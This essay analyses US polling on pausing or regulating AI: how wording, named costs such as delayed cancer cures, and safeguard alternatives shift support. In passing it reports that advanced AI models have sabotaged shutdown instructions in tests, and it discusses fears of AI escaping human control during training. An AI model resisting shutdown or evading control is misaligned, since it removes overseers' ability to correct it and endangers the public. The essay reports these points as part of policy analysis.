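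The breadth of the proposal probably matters more than these details. AI Impacts records that in Public First's March 2023 poll, only 24% thought "banning new research into AI" was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. Opinion on a six-month pause on some AI development was roughly the reverse. Here the change in wording changes the policy, so the different answers are weak evidence that people have no real views.

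### When people hear both sides

Dennis Chong and James Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) describes experiments on how opinions change when people hear competing arguments. One of the two issues tested was a proposal to limit urban growth. Some participants read one argument, others read a combination, and a control group read none. The arguments included preserving open space on one side and higher housing costs on the other. Separate participants had rated how persuasive each argument was, so the experiments could compare strong arguments with weak ones.

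A strong argument moved opinion when people heard it alone. When people heard strong arguments on both sides, average opinion ended up near that of the control group. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. A weak argument had little effect, and could push people toward the other side when they also heard a strong opposing argument.

If the same applies to AI, a question that gives good arguments on both sides should produce about the same support as one that gives none. YouGov's results fit this prediction, with 60% support when people read arguments from both sides and 57% when they read none, although the sample was too small to confirm it. The research also implies that support depends on which drawback of a slowdown the question names. A delayed cancer treatment may be a strong argument against a slowdown, while "slower innovation" may be a weak one. An "even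 if" question that mentions the treatment but no danger from AI would then measure how people respond to only one side of the debate, and support might recover once they heard the other side.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, reports a larger effect of counterarguments, but on beliefs about risk rather than support for a pause. It describes four polls of about 570 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one argument, and gave a new estimate. In the first poll, where counterarguments appeared below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In the main poll, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them.

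The first poll was very small, but chance is unlikely to explain its result. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about once in 80 tries. The two polls had different participants, and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign them, so the counterarguments may not be the only cause of the difference.

AI Impacts also included a control argument, which presented AI's possible contribution to music production as a threat to humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates of the danger. People may call an argument compelling because it is clearly written or because agreeing is polite. This is another reason to discount the University of Maryland's finding that at least 40% of respondents found the argument about lost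 benefits convincing and still favored AI tests.

### A poll with the opposite slant

Most sponsors of these polls favor caution, so a poll from a group worried about overregulation is a useful check. McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich 360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, surveyed 2,000 registered voters from 11 to 14 May 2024. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), from America's New Majority Project, presents the results. At first, 66% preferred policies that put limits on AI development and 19% preferred policies that let Americans develop it "as quickly as possible".

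The pollsters then told respondents that slowing American AI could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in the technology. They asked which threatened Americans' safety more, rapid AI development at home or a Chinese lead in AI, and whether respondents trusted the party to comply with international limits. When they repeated the first question, support for limits had fallen to 50% and support for rapid development had risen to 33%.

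The 16-point fall is much larger than the one-point difference in YouGov's experiment. The cost here was Chinese leadership rather than lost medicines or growth, but the results show who changed their minds:

| Generation | Saw Chinese leadership as the greater risk | Preferred limits at first | Preferred limits after the questions on China | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 49% | 73% | 52% | −21 |
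| Generation X | 44% | 65% | 46% | −19 |
| Millennials | 41% | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Generation Z | 23% | 55% | 53% | −2 |

Support for limits fell most in the generations that were most worried about China, and hardly at all among the youngest voters, who were the least worried. This suggests that naming a drawback lowers support mainly among people who believe the drawback is real and care about it. The pattern isn't conclusive, because older voters' support also started higher and had more room to fall.

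The poll can't show how much of the fall came from the information about China. The same people answered the question twice, and the second version began with "Now", which hints that a new answer might be appropriate. Some people may have changed their answers to be cooperative. Others may have repeated their first answer to look consistent, which would make the true effect larger than 16 points. America's New Majority Project concludes that the Chinese threat "can soften support" for restrictions but that rapid development still has only minority support.

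### How to isolate the effect of a named cost

A split-sample experiment avoids this problem because each person sees only one version. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares supporting a pause and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in each group.

Suppose 65% of 500 people support a pause when the question doesn't mention its cost, and 60% of another 500 support it when the question does. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the 5-point fall could be due to chance. If the true effect were 5 points, an experiment of this size would find a difference larger than its margin of error only about 37% of the time. The other 63% of the time, a careless writer might report that naming the cost "made no difference".

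Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people needed for each wording is then

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 0.84 is the value that gives the 80% chance. A fall from 65% to 60% requires about 1,470 people per wording, or 2,940 in total. If the answers needed weights as unequal as those in AIPI's June 2026 survey, the figure would be about 2,700 per wording. YouGov's 2023 experiment, with about 333 people per wording, had an 80% chance of detecting only a fall of about 11 points.

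Any "even if" clause signals that the proposal has a drawback, and some people may become more hesitant whatever the drawback is. A large sample therefore wouldn't be enough to show that people were responding to the specific drawback named. The pollster could check this by telling a third group about a trivial drawback, such as a delay to new photo-editing features. If support fell as much in that group as in the group told about medicine, respondents would be reacting to the form of the question.

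Pollsters could show other groups delays of different lengths. People who consider the loss of medical benefits should be less willing to support a pause that delays new medicines by ten years than one that delays them by six months. Equal support for both would give skeptics strong evidence that respondents weren't considering the size of the loss. If support fell steadily as the delay grew, the answers would be more credible, and pollsters could estimate how long a delay the public would tolerate.

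A conjoint experiment tests several features at once by asking people to choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this method for AI regulation in the workplace, policing and warfare. Its proposals vary in who regulates, whether the rules are national or international, and whether they aim to strengthen safety or innovation. Choosing an innovation goal is different from accepting a loss in return for safety, but a similar experiment could include one, such as a delay to medicines or a fall in economic growth.

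### More support than opposition in most versions

People who trust the polls can reasonably reply to the skeptics that supporters of a limited pause outnumber opponents in most versions of the question. The table includes several of the polls above, a June 2023 YouGov poll, and Verasight's 2025 poll. The last column leaves out people who were neutral or unsure, since some polls made those answers easier to choose than others did.

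| Proposal and date | Reported by | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, with technology leaders' warning, 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| Same wording, 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| Six-month pause, no arguments, 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Six-month pause, with warning and critics' reply, 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | 60% | 20% | 75% |
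| Pause, with leaders on both sides, 14 April 2023 | Elsey and Moss | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| Six-month pause, June 2023 | AI Impacts | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| Legally enforced pause on advanced research, July 2023 | AI Impacts | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place, July–August 2025 | Verasight | 67% | 16% | 81% |

Among people who took a side, support for a pause ranges from about two-thirds to more than four-fifths, so a campaigner could pick whichever figure was more useful. But opponents don't come close to a majority in any row. In the America's New Majority Project poll, more voters wanted limits on AI than wanted the fastest possible development, even after hearing about China.

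The agreement between these polls is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests, because most of them ask about the same proposal in nearly the same words. Rethink Priorities deliberately copied YouGov's question. If "six-month" and "some kinds" make a pause sound harmless, most of the results share that bias. AIPI and Verasight used different wordings and still found more support than opposition, but both asked about pauses without mentioning a downside.

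People's answers were also too consistent for most of them to have been guesses. Elsey and Moss found that support for a pause was higher among people who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought extinction more likely. People who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Some respondents may have adjusted their answers to make them consistent, but random answers wouldn't produce this pattern.

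Opinions have probably become firmer since 2023, because people have heard much more about AI. The share who weren't sure about AI's pace was 19% in the 2023 AIMS survey and 12% in the Economist/YouGov poll of May and June 2026, though the two polls used different samples and wordings. Although the later poll offered both a middle answer and "don't know", 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

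## The view that the public wants safeguards rather than a halt

A third interpretation is that most people want the government to make AI companies take precautions, and they choose a halt mainly when pollsters don't offer that option. If this is right, support for a halt should be high when the alternative is no rules and low when it is strict rules, even if pollsters don't mention any downsides of a halt.

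The two-thirds baseline support for a pause is consistent with this view. The pause in Verasight's 2025 question would last until stronger regulations are in place, so some supporters may mainly want the regulations. A support-or-oppose question also leaves people to imagine what happens without a pause, and many may picture companies continuing with few rules. CBS News' finding that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it also fits this view.

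### Three policies, two at a time

The best evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI's) June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. AIPI described three policies and asked people to choose between two of them at a time:

- **No regulation.** Companies that produce AI models would face no additional rules, and all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users.
- **A temporary ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until more research proves they would be safe.
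- **Safeguards**, which AIPI calls "regulatory guardrails". Companies would have to meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models. The models would need protections against extreme risks, such as people using AI to make bioweapons or AI escaping human control.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
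| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Safeguards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The AI Policy Institute (2026) results by group show a base of 1,007 for each of these questions, so the same people answered all three and their answers can be compared, even though the methodology mentions split-sample experiments. Since 63% chose the ban over no regulation and only 21% chose it over safeguards, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over safeguards. They make up at least two-thirds of those who chose it over no regulation. Some of them may have become unsure, but at least 29% of all voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation and safeguards over the ban.

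These answers are consistent with each other, since anyone who likes safeguards best and no regulation least would give them. AIPI described the ban in almost the same words both times, so the answers don't fit the skeptics' suspicion that people respond mostly to how a pollster describes a halt.

Groups that disagreed about the ban when the alternative was no regulation mostly agreed once the alternative was safeguards:

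| Group | Chose the ban over no regulation | Chose the ban over safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 58% | 21% |
| Women | 68% | 21% |
| Aged 35 to 49 | 53% | 20% |
| Aged 65 and over | 74% | 21% |
| Democrats | 73% | 26% |
| Republicans | 56% | 18% |
| College graduates | 63% | 13% |
| No college degree | 63% | 25% |

Women chose the ban over no regulation more often than men did, but only because more men favored no regulation (26%, against 10% of women). The gap disappeared when that option was removed. A pollster who had offered only those two options might have concluded that women are keener on halting AI than men are.

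Education is the exception. Graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to choose the ban over no regulation, but non-graduates were about twice as likely to still choose it when the alternative was safeguards. Non-graduates may have less faith that regulation works, though AIPI didn't ask about this.

### The same choices in January 2025

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had asked about nearly the same three policies in January 2025, in a poll of 1,228 people for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. In *AIPI Toplines* (2025), respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%. They preferred safeguards to the ban by 58% to 20%, and safeguards to no regulation by 73% to 7%.

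Support for the ban over no regulation therefore rose by 15 points in 17 months, while support for the ban over safeguards hardly changed. Much of the rise came from people making up their minds, as the share who were unsure fell from 34% to 19%. Among those who chose a side, support for the ban rose from 73% to 79% when the alternative was no regulation and fell from 26% to 24% when it was safeguards. The 2026 poll also covered only likely voters, who may be more likely to have an opinion. At most, the public has turned further against unregulated AI, and it doesn't seem to have moved from wanting safeguards to wanting a ban.

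The 2025 safeguards were stricter, because companies could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified that they had "properly accounted for extreme risks". The 2026 version dropped the board and was at least as popular, so voters don't appear to have chosen safeguards for their strictness. They may not have read the details closely, or they may distrust government boards.

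Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* concludes that the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than let it go unchecked. This overstates the result, because the ban would have applied only to systems larger than existing ones, and 48%, less than a majority, supported it.

The preference for safeguards over no regulation is the best established of the three results. In January and February 2026, the AI Policy Institute polled likely voters in ten closely contested House districts and in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both polls, 81% preferred safeguards, while 8% in the House districts and 6% in the Senate states preferred no regulation (*New Polling*, 2026). But these polls provide little evidence about support for a halt, because they didn't offer one as an option.

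### A better alternative, not a stated cost

AIPI says its central questions came "with the counterargument attached." That is true of several questions on testing and review, but not of these three. Their published wording describes each policy without any argument against it, and there is no mention of slower innovation, let alone a delayed cure, slower growth or higher prices.

The drop from 63% to 21% therefore shows how people respond when offered a better alternative to a ban, not how they respond when told what benefits they would lose under one. Some voters may have preferred safeguards because they hope AI will find new medicines. Others may have thought a ban too heavy-handed, or simply liked the sound of "guardrails" better than "ban", and their answers would look the same.

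The result is also consistent with the view that the public would accept large losses for safety. As AIPI worded it, the safeguards option protects people from bioweapons and from AI that evades human control, while letting companies keep building more powerful systems. The ban also offers protection, but everyone has to wait for those systems. Even a voter who would give up a great deal for safety has no reason to do so if safeguards would work just as well.

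### Local data centers

AIPI repeated the exercise with data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. It asked the same 1,007 people about data centers in their own community:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers with AI safeguards, or with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| No new data centers, or data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
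| No new data centers, or data centers with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for a local ban falls from 57% to 38% once the alternative includes safeguards, so at least 19% of voters chose the ban only when the alternative lacked them. This pattern is much weaker than the earlier one, since the local ban kept two-thirds of its support against safeguards, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. Democrats split evenly between the local ban and safeguards, 44% to 44%. The minimum share of all voters who switched from the local ban to the safeguards option is only 4%, because up to 15% could have moved to "not sure" instead.

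The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for a data center with safeguards, but that majority appears only when the alternative is a data center without them. When people could choose to have no data center, 47% accepted one with safeguards. That is a plurality, and the nine-point lead is not much larger than chance could produce.

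The safeguards probably had less effect because they addressed the wrong problem. They could include safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, but nothing about electricity bills, water or noise. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a Navigator Research survey in which the most appealing approach to building data centers was one that protects consumers from high costs and environmental damage. Someone worried about their electricity bill has little reason to welcome a data center just because its AI has passed a safety test. People seem to accept safeguards in place of a ban when the safeguards address what worries them.

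A local ban is also a poor test of support for slowing AI, because a company that can't build in one town can often build in another.

### Colson's "third way"

Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, gave this interpretation to TIME in 2024. He said that, from what he saw in the polling, "stopping AI development is not seen as an option", but people also saw giving the industry free rein as risky. He said they therefore wanted "some third way", which he described as AI development with guardrails.

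The 2026 choices partly support this view. Voters overwhelmingly wanted guardrails, but 63% chose a ban when the alternative was no regulation, so most of them saw stopping more powerful AI as an option, though not their first choice.

The poll TIME reported also complicates Colson's claim. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop *any* country from developing powerful AI, through safety limits and demanding tests. Only 23% wanted the country to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option combines the aim of a halt with the methods of the third way, so it is unclear which part people liked.

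Colson may have had another AIPI poll in mind, which surveyed 1,481 voters from 1 to 5 June, evidently in 2024. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* describes four approaches, ranging from pausing the whole technology to letting companies develop it freely. It reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures and 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Those shares add to 104%, so they can't come from a single choice among the four. The release doesn't give the share who preferred a pause, which would test Colson's claim.

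### Safeguards that work like a halt

In AIPI's June 2026 survey, support for safeguards was often hard to tell apart from support for a halt. Safeguards were chosen by 66% of voters over a temporary ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe. But 82% agreed that companies should hold off on building AI that is smarter than people until they have shown that they can control it, so at least 48% gave both answers.

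Some of this is probably because people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. But the two policies also cover different systems. AIPI's ban would stop anything more powerful than today's models, including a slightly better chatbot, while the statement concerns only AI smarter than people. A voter can sensibly want safeguards for the chatbot and also want to halt superintelligence.

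The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 supports this explanation. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% said AI that far exceeds the best human performance at almost all mental tasks should never be developed. Another 34% said companies should develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. Together, 64% chose some form of halt, about three times the share that chose AIPI's broader ban over safeguards. However, the institute campaigns for a halt, and the people surveyed had just read that critics warn of "extreme risks" and proponents promise "enormous benefits". The two surveys' questions also differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the type of AI.

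Many respondents supported both a halt and safeguards when the same survey let them rate several policies separately. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% favored an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both.

When people rate policies separately, they can also support opposing ones. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group, so some of them must have supported both. AIPI's forced choices at least require people to say which policy they prefer.

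Some safeguards become a halt when the government uses them. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of 1,690 adults supported federal authority to block a risky AI system. If regulators blocked every system more powerful than today's, companies might still build such systems but could not release them. The public's preference for safeguards is therefore partly about whether companies may proceed by default. Safeguards let them proceed unless something is wrong, while AIPI's ban would stop them until research shows that nothing is wrong.

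### The pause advocates' reply

AIPI's safeguards option requires guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control. People who want a pause or a ban can object that this assumes someone knows how to build such guardrails, and that a law requiring them doesn't make anyone safe if nobody does.

Nobody seems to have published a reply of this kind to AIPI's poll, but advocates have made the underlying argument elsewhere. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, is aimed at readers who think the technical routes to a solution are "too unpromising and hard to coordinate on" to justify going ahead. Tristan Harris, who signed a statement against building superintelligence, warned that neither the United States nor China wins by building something they "demonstrably cannot control" (quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence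 For Now*, by the blogger thezvi).

The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* goes further, claiming that "we now know there is no solution" to the problem of controlling AI. It cites a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and one researcher's argument is weak support for so strong a claim. But the objection to AIPI's question requires only that nobody has a solution yet. AIPI's own report acknowledges this, noting that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem and that advanced models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests. A voter who read only the question would not have known this.

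Some supporters of a prohibition do not dismiss safeguards. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute warns against rushing toward superintelligence "without safeguards", which suggests that adequate ones might be possible.

Defenders of safeguards can answer that a strict requirement solves the problem by itself, because a company that can't show its model will stay under human control can't release it. This works only if regulators reject weak evidence and the danger begins at release. Pause advocates who fear that a system could escape during training or internal testing would want the law to apply before anyone builds it.

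A simple calculation shows why the disagreement matters for reading the poll. Let $p$ be the chance that safeguards fail where a ban would have prevented the harm, $L$ the size of that harm, and $B$ the benefits that a ban would delay or lose. Someone who weighs the expected results prefers safeguards when

$$pL < B$$

A person who thinks the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the lost benefits should choose safeguards only if the chance of failure is below 0.1%. AIPI's description gives voters little reason to think that safeguards might fail, so $p$ may seem close to zero, and then even people who care very little about AI's benefits would choose safeguards. Naming a delayed cure would draw attention to $B$, but AIPI's question doesn't test the pause advocates' argument, which is about $p$.

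### A question that would separate the two readings

A pollster could test whether people prefer safeguards because they dislike halts or because they assume safeguards work. Three randomly assigned groups would each choose between AIPI's temporary ban and its safeguards. The first would get the question as it stands. The second would first read: "Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that AI more powerful than today's stays under human control." The third would read that sentence and then a reply, such as: "Others say that safeguards can improve as the technology does, and that companies can learn how to control it only by building it."

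If support for the ban stayed near 21% in all three groups, the third reading would be much stronger, because people would be choosing safeguards even after learning that they might not work. If support rose well above 21% in the second group and stayed there in the third, many voters' preference for safeguards would depend on an assumption that pause advocates reject. If support rose in the second group but not in the third, that would suggest that people were responding to whichever argument they had heard.

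The experiment wouldn't have to be large. With about 300 people in each of two groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 31%. It would need about 550 in each if the answers had to be weighted as unequally as those in AIPI's June survey.

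## When the cost is delayed cures

Nobody appears to have published a split-sample experiment on how support for an AI pause changes when the question mentions delayed cures. This is the largest gap in the evidence, since people would probably mind that delay more than any other loss from a pause.

Some polls have covered related questions. YouGov's 2023 experiment added a claim about enormous benefits but didn't specify them, and the question that Axios reported in 2025 referred to delayed "breakthroughs" without saying what kind. Everyone in the University of Maryland's survey read that AI may help create life-saving drugs, so there was no comparison group, and the survey asked about testing software, not about a pause.

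Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports on a January 2024 question that gave 1,000 adults reasons for each side. The reason for speeding up was that faster development would make "our lives better and our economies richer". The reasons for slowing down were that AI posed safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods. On a seven-point scale, 47% leaned toward slowing down, 24% leaned toward speeding up and 29% chose the midpoint. Respondents could have counted surviving cancer as part of a better life, but they would have had to think of it unprompted.

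### Medical research and bioweapons

The closest question about medicine concerns a single kind of AI. AIPI's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* describes a poll of 1,114 people on 25 and 26 March, apparently in 2024, with a margin of error of 5.1 points. Respondents considered an AI that could do research to help people live longer and healthier lives, but could also help create more powerful biological weapons and viruses. They chose between never developing it, developing it in a "slow, careful, and regulated manner", and letting private companies develop it freely. AIPI asked the same about four other uses:

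| What the AI could do | What else it could do | Never develop | Develop slowly, with regulation | Develop freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research for longer, healthier lives | Create biological weapons and viruses | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| Protect computers from cyberattacks | Launch cyberattacks | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Write elegantly | Send scam emails | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Make riveting movies | Make fake videos smearing public figures | 53% | 40% | 7% |
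| Make beautiful art | Produce child pornography | 63% | 32% | 5% |

According to AIPI's headline, voters think the potential of such systems doesn't make up for the risks. That fits the bottom three rows, where majorities would never develop the AI, but not medicine, where 67% would develop it in some form.

The medical benefit probably influenced people. A new virus could kill far more people than a scam email, yet the share who wanted to rule out the medical AI was 18 points lower than the share who wanted to rule out the writing AI. If respondents had considered only the severity of the harm, more of them should have wanted to rule out the medical AI. However, the cybersecurity row is almost identical to the medical one and doesn't involve a cure. Voters may have been more willing to take risks for something useful than for movies and art. They may also have thought scams and fake videos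 were more likely than bioweapons.

The 33% who would never develop the medical AI accepted, at least hypothetically, a larger sacrifice than any pause requires, because they gave up its discoveries permanently. The 60% who chose slow development gave up little, since their option included both the research and protection from its dangers. As AIPI describes the question, respondents weren't told that anyone would wait longer for treatment. AIPI also reports, without giving figures, that voters opposed developing these systems when regulation wasn't an option. This resembles the June 2026 results, in which a ban did well against no regulation and badly against safeguards.

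### How much people expect from AI in medicine

In the CBS News survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, most people thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop it completely. CBS News attributes the reluctance to stop AI to this belief and to a perceived need to compete with China. That is plausible, but the survey asked about each belief separately, so it can't show which one made people reluctant. Most of those who thought breakthroughs were possible may still have wanted a slowdown.

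Quinnipiac University, which calls randomly chosen phone numbers, has asked about medicine twice. In April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59% of 1,562 adults thought AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances". In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, only 43% of 1,397 adults thought so about "health care". The change of wording means that the drop isn't a trend, but two other questions kept their wording and give some idea of how much opinion had moved:

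| Subject | More good, 2025 | More good, 2026 | More harm, 2025 | More harm, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day life | 38% | 34% | 44% | 55% |
| Education | 32% | 27% | 54% | 64% |
| "Medical advances" in 2025, "health care" in 2026 | 59% | 43% | 24% | 45% |

The "more good" share fell by 16 points on medicine, compared with four or five points on daily life and education. If opinion about medicine had worsened only as much as opinion about the other two subjects, the new wording would account for about 11 points of the drop. The rise in "more harm" gives nearly the same estimate. Both estimates are rough because views of medical AI may have worsened faster.

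A wording effect of that size would make sense. "Medical advances" implies that medicine improves, whereas "health care" includes parts of the system that people dislike. In 2025, for example, 71% told Quinnipiac University that they wouldn't be comfortable with an AI tool screening health insurance claims. Saying that a pause would delay "medical advances" might therefore reduce support for it more than saying it would delay "AI in health care", even if both phrases referred to the same research.

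In 2026, Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% wanted only the human, and 81% wanted both. One of the university's computer scientists took this as a sign of distrust in AI. But the 81% didn't have to accept worse results, because a doctor working with the tool might do at least as well as the tool alone. Only the 14% clearly turned down the medical benefit they had been asked to assume.

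### Why many people might not change their minds

Some supporters of a slowdown may already have taken the medical benefits into account, so reminding them about new treatments wouldn't tell them anything new. In the 2025 Quinnipiac survey, 59% expected AI to do more good than harm for medical advances and 69% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. At least 28% of adults therefore held both views, which is nearly half of those who were hopeful about medicine. At least 21% expected a net medical benefit without expecting AI to do more good than harm in their own daily lives.

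Expecting a great deal from AI can also make people more cautious, because someone who believes it can design a cure for cancer can easily believe it can design a virus. In its March poll, AIPI found that 59% of voters considered AI a uniquely powerful technology and 19% considered it a technology like many others. In the first group, 91% preferred a slower, controlled approach to giving everyone access to the benefits as soon as possible, compared with 78% in the second.

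Other people may not believe that the cures are coming. Gallup found in 2026 that Americans still thought AI was worse than people at giving medical advice, although the share saying so had fallen by five points since 2023. Giving advice is a different skill from discovering drugs, but respondents may well judge one by the other. Sick people aren't necessarily more hopeful. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, an advocacy group, surveyed cancer patients and survivors for *Survivor Views on Artificial Intelligence and FDA Medical Product Reviews* (2025) and found that 33% expected AI to have a positive impact on health care, 28% expected a negative one and 39% had mixed expectations.

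A respondent who thinks clinical trials are the slow part of developing a drug could accept that AI will help medicine and still reasonably reject the claim that a two-year pause in AI means a two-year delay in cures. Even if an AI system designed a promising drug in an afternoon, researchers would still have to test it on patients and wait for the results.

People are also used to waiting for medicines. Drug safety trials delay treatments for years, and some patients die in the meantime. Voters who accept this delay for drugs may accept a similar one for AI. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey wanted a drug-style review for AI.

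Finally, respondents may assume that medical research would continue during a pause, as many opponents of superintelligence argue. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to gene therapy and cancer vaccines as research that doesn't need superintelligence, and says that narrowly focused AI can speed it up. Johnnie Moore and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes as supporters of a prohibition, both want AI tools that help cure diseases, and Moore wants to "rapidly develop" them.

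Whether they are right depends on where the cures would come from. If specialized tools would find most of them, a ban on superintelligence would delay few treatments. But according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, anyone who thinks humans might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of AI that can do the research work of humans. On that view, a pause might well prohibit the general-purpose AI researchers that matter most, and an exemption for narrow medical tools would save only some of the lost time. Poll respondents can't be expected to settle this, but when a question doesn't mention an exemption, they also have to guess whether there would be one.

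### Why cures might matter more than other costs

Unlike "slower innovation," a delayed cancer drug has obvious victims. Tristan Harris doubts that superintelligence would cure cancer, but in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* he calls the promise "incredibly powerful and seductive." He notes that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year and that nearly everyone knows someone who has died of it, as his mother did in 2018. He says that if the promise is true, anyone who slows the technology down is in effect letting people die.

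Supporters of faster development call these deaths an "invisible graveyard" because nobody can identify, even afterwards, the people a drug would have saved if it had existed. Naming a disease makes some of those people identifiable. A woman whose brother has pancreatic cancer knows he might need a new treatment, and she may react very differently to "a five-year delay" in finding one than to "slower AI development".

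The possible loss is large, even on modest assumptions. Let $D$ be the number of people a disease kills each year, $f$ the share of those deaths that a new treatment would prevent, $t$ the delay in years and $q$ the chance that a pause really causes the delay. The expected number of additional deaths is roughly

$$q \times f \times D \times t$$

By Harris's figure of 10 million cancer deaths a year, a treatment that prevented 5% of them would save 500,000 people annually. A pause that was certain to delay the treatment by five years would lead to about 2.5 million additional deaths. If the pause instead had a one-in-ten chance of delaying it by six months, the expected number of additional deaths would be 25,000. A question that says a pause "would delay new treatments" covers both cases, although the expected deaths are a hundred times higher in the first.

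Even if the larger figure is right, a pause could still be worthwhile. If the same pause reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8 million lives in expectation, given a world population of about 8 billion. The Planned Obsolescence post takes both sides of this calculation seriously. It notes that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced technology could prevent, but it still favors moving much more slowly on powerful AI.

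Cancer patients and survivors are probably more sensitive to delay than most people, but the little evidence about them is mixed. ACS CAN describes them as eager to get new treatments with as little delay as possible. Yet they gave only tempered support when asked about using AI in drug reviews if changes to the regulator's budget made reviews longer. They may have worried that an unsafe drug would be approved, a risk they would bear themselves. The survey therefore doesn't show how they would feel about a pause that made them wait to protect everyone else.

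### Four versions of a question about cures

A pollster could learn much more by randomly assigning respondents to four versions of a question that differ only in the middle. All four would begin, "A proposed law would pause the building of AI systems more powerful than today's until the government has safety rules for them." They would end, "Do you support or oppose this law, or are you not sure?"

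| Version | Wording in the middle |
|---|---|
| No cost | (nothing) |
| Vague delay | "The pause would delay some new medical treatments." |
| Named treatment | "Without more powerful general-purpose AI, an effective new treatment for pancreatic cancer would reach patients five years later." |
| Named treatment, medical AI exempt | "The pause would not apply to AI built only for medical research. But without more powerful general-purpose AI, an effective new treatment for pancreatic cancer would still reach patients five years later." |

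If support for a slowdown were lower among people who read about a vague delay in cures than among people who read about no drawback, the medical loss could be the reason. But any drawback might make people hesitate, so the pollster would also need a group that reads about a trivial one.

Naming the treatment could lower support, because a disease and a date make the loss easier to imagine. It could also raise support, because some people who read about "some new medical treatments" will have pictured a larger loss, such as dozens of drugs delayed by decades. The wording adds both the disease and the length of the delay, so separating their effects would require a fifth group told only that some treatments would arrive five years later.

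The exemption is the most informative addition. Patients wait five years with or without it, so someone who cared only about the wait would give the same answer to both versions. If support rose with the exemption, some respondents probably objected more to the government blocking medical research than to the delay itself, or they may have stopped believing in the delay once they read that medical AI could continue. Asking "Do you think this treatment would really arrive later because of the law?" would help distinguish between these explanations.

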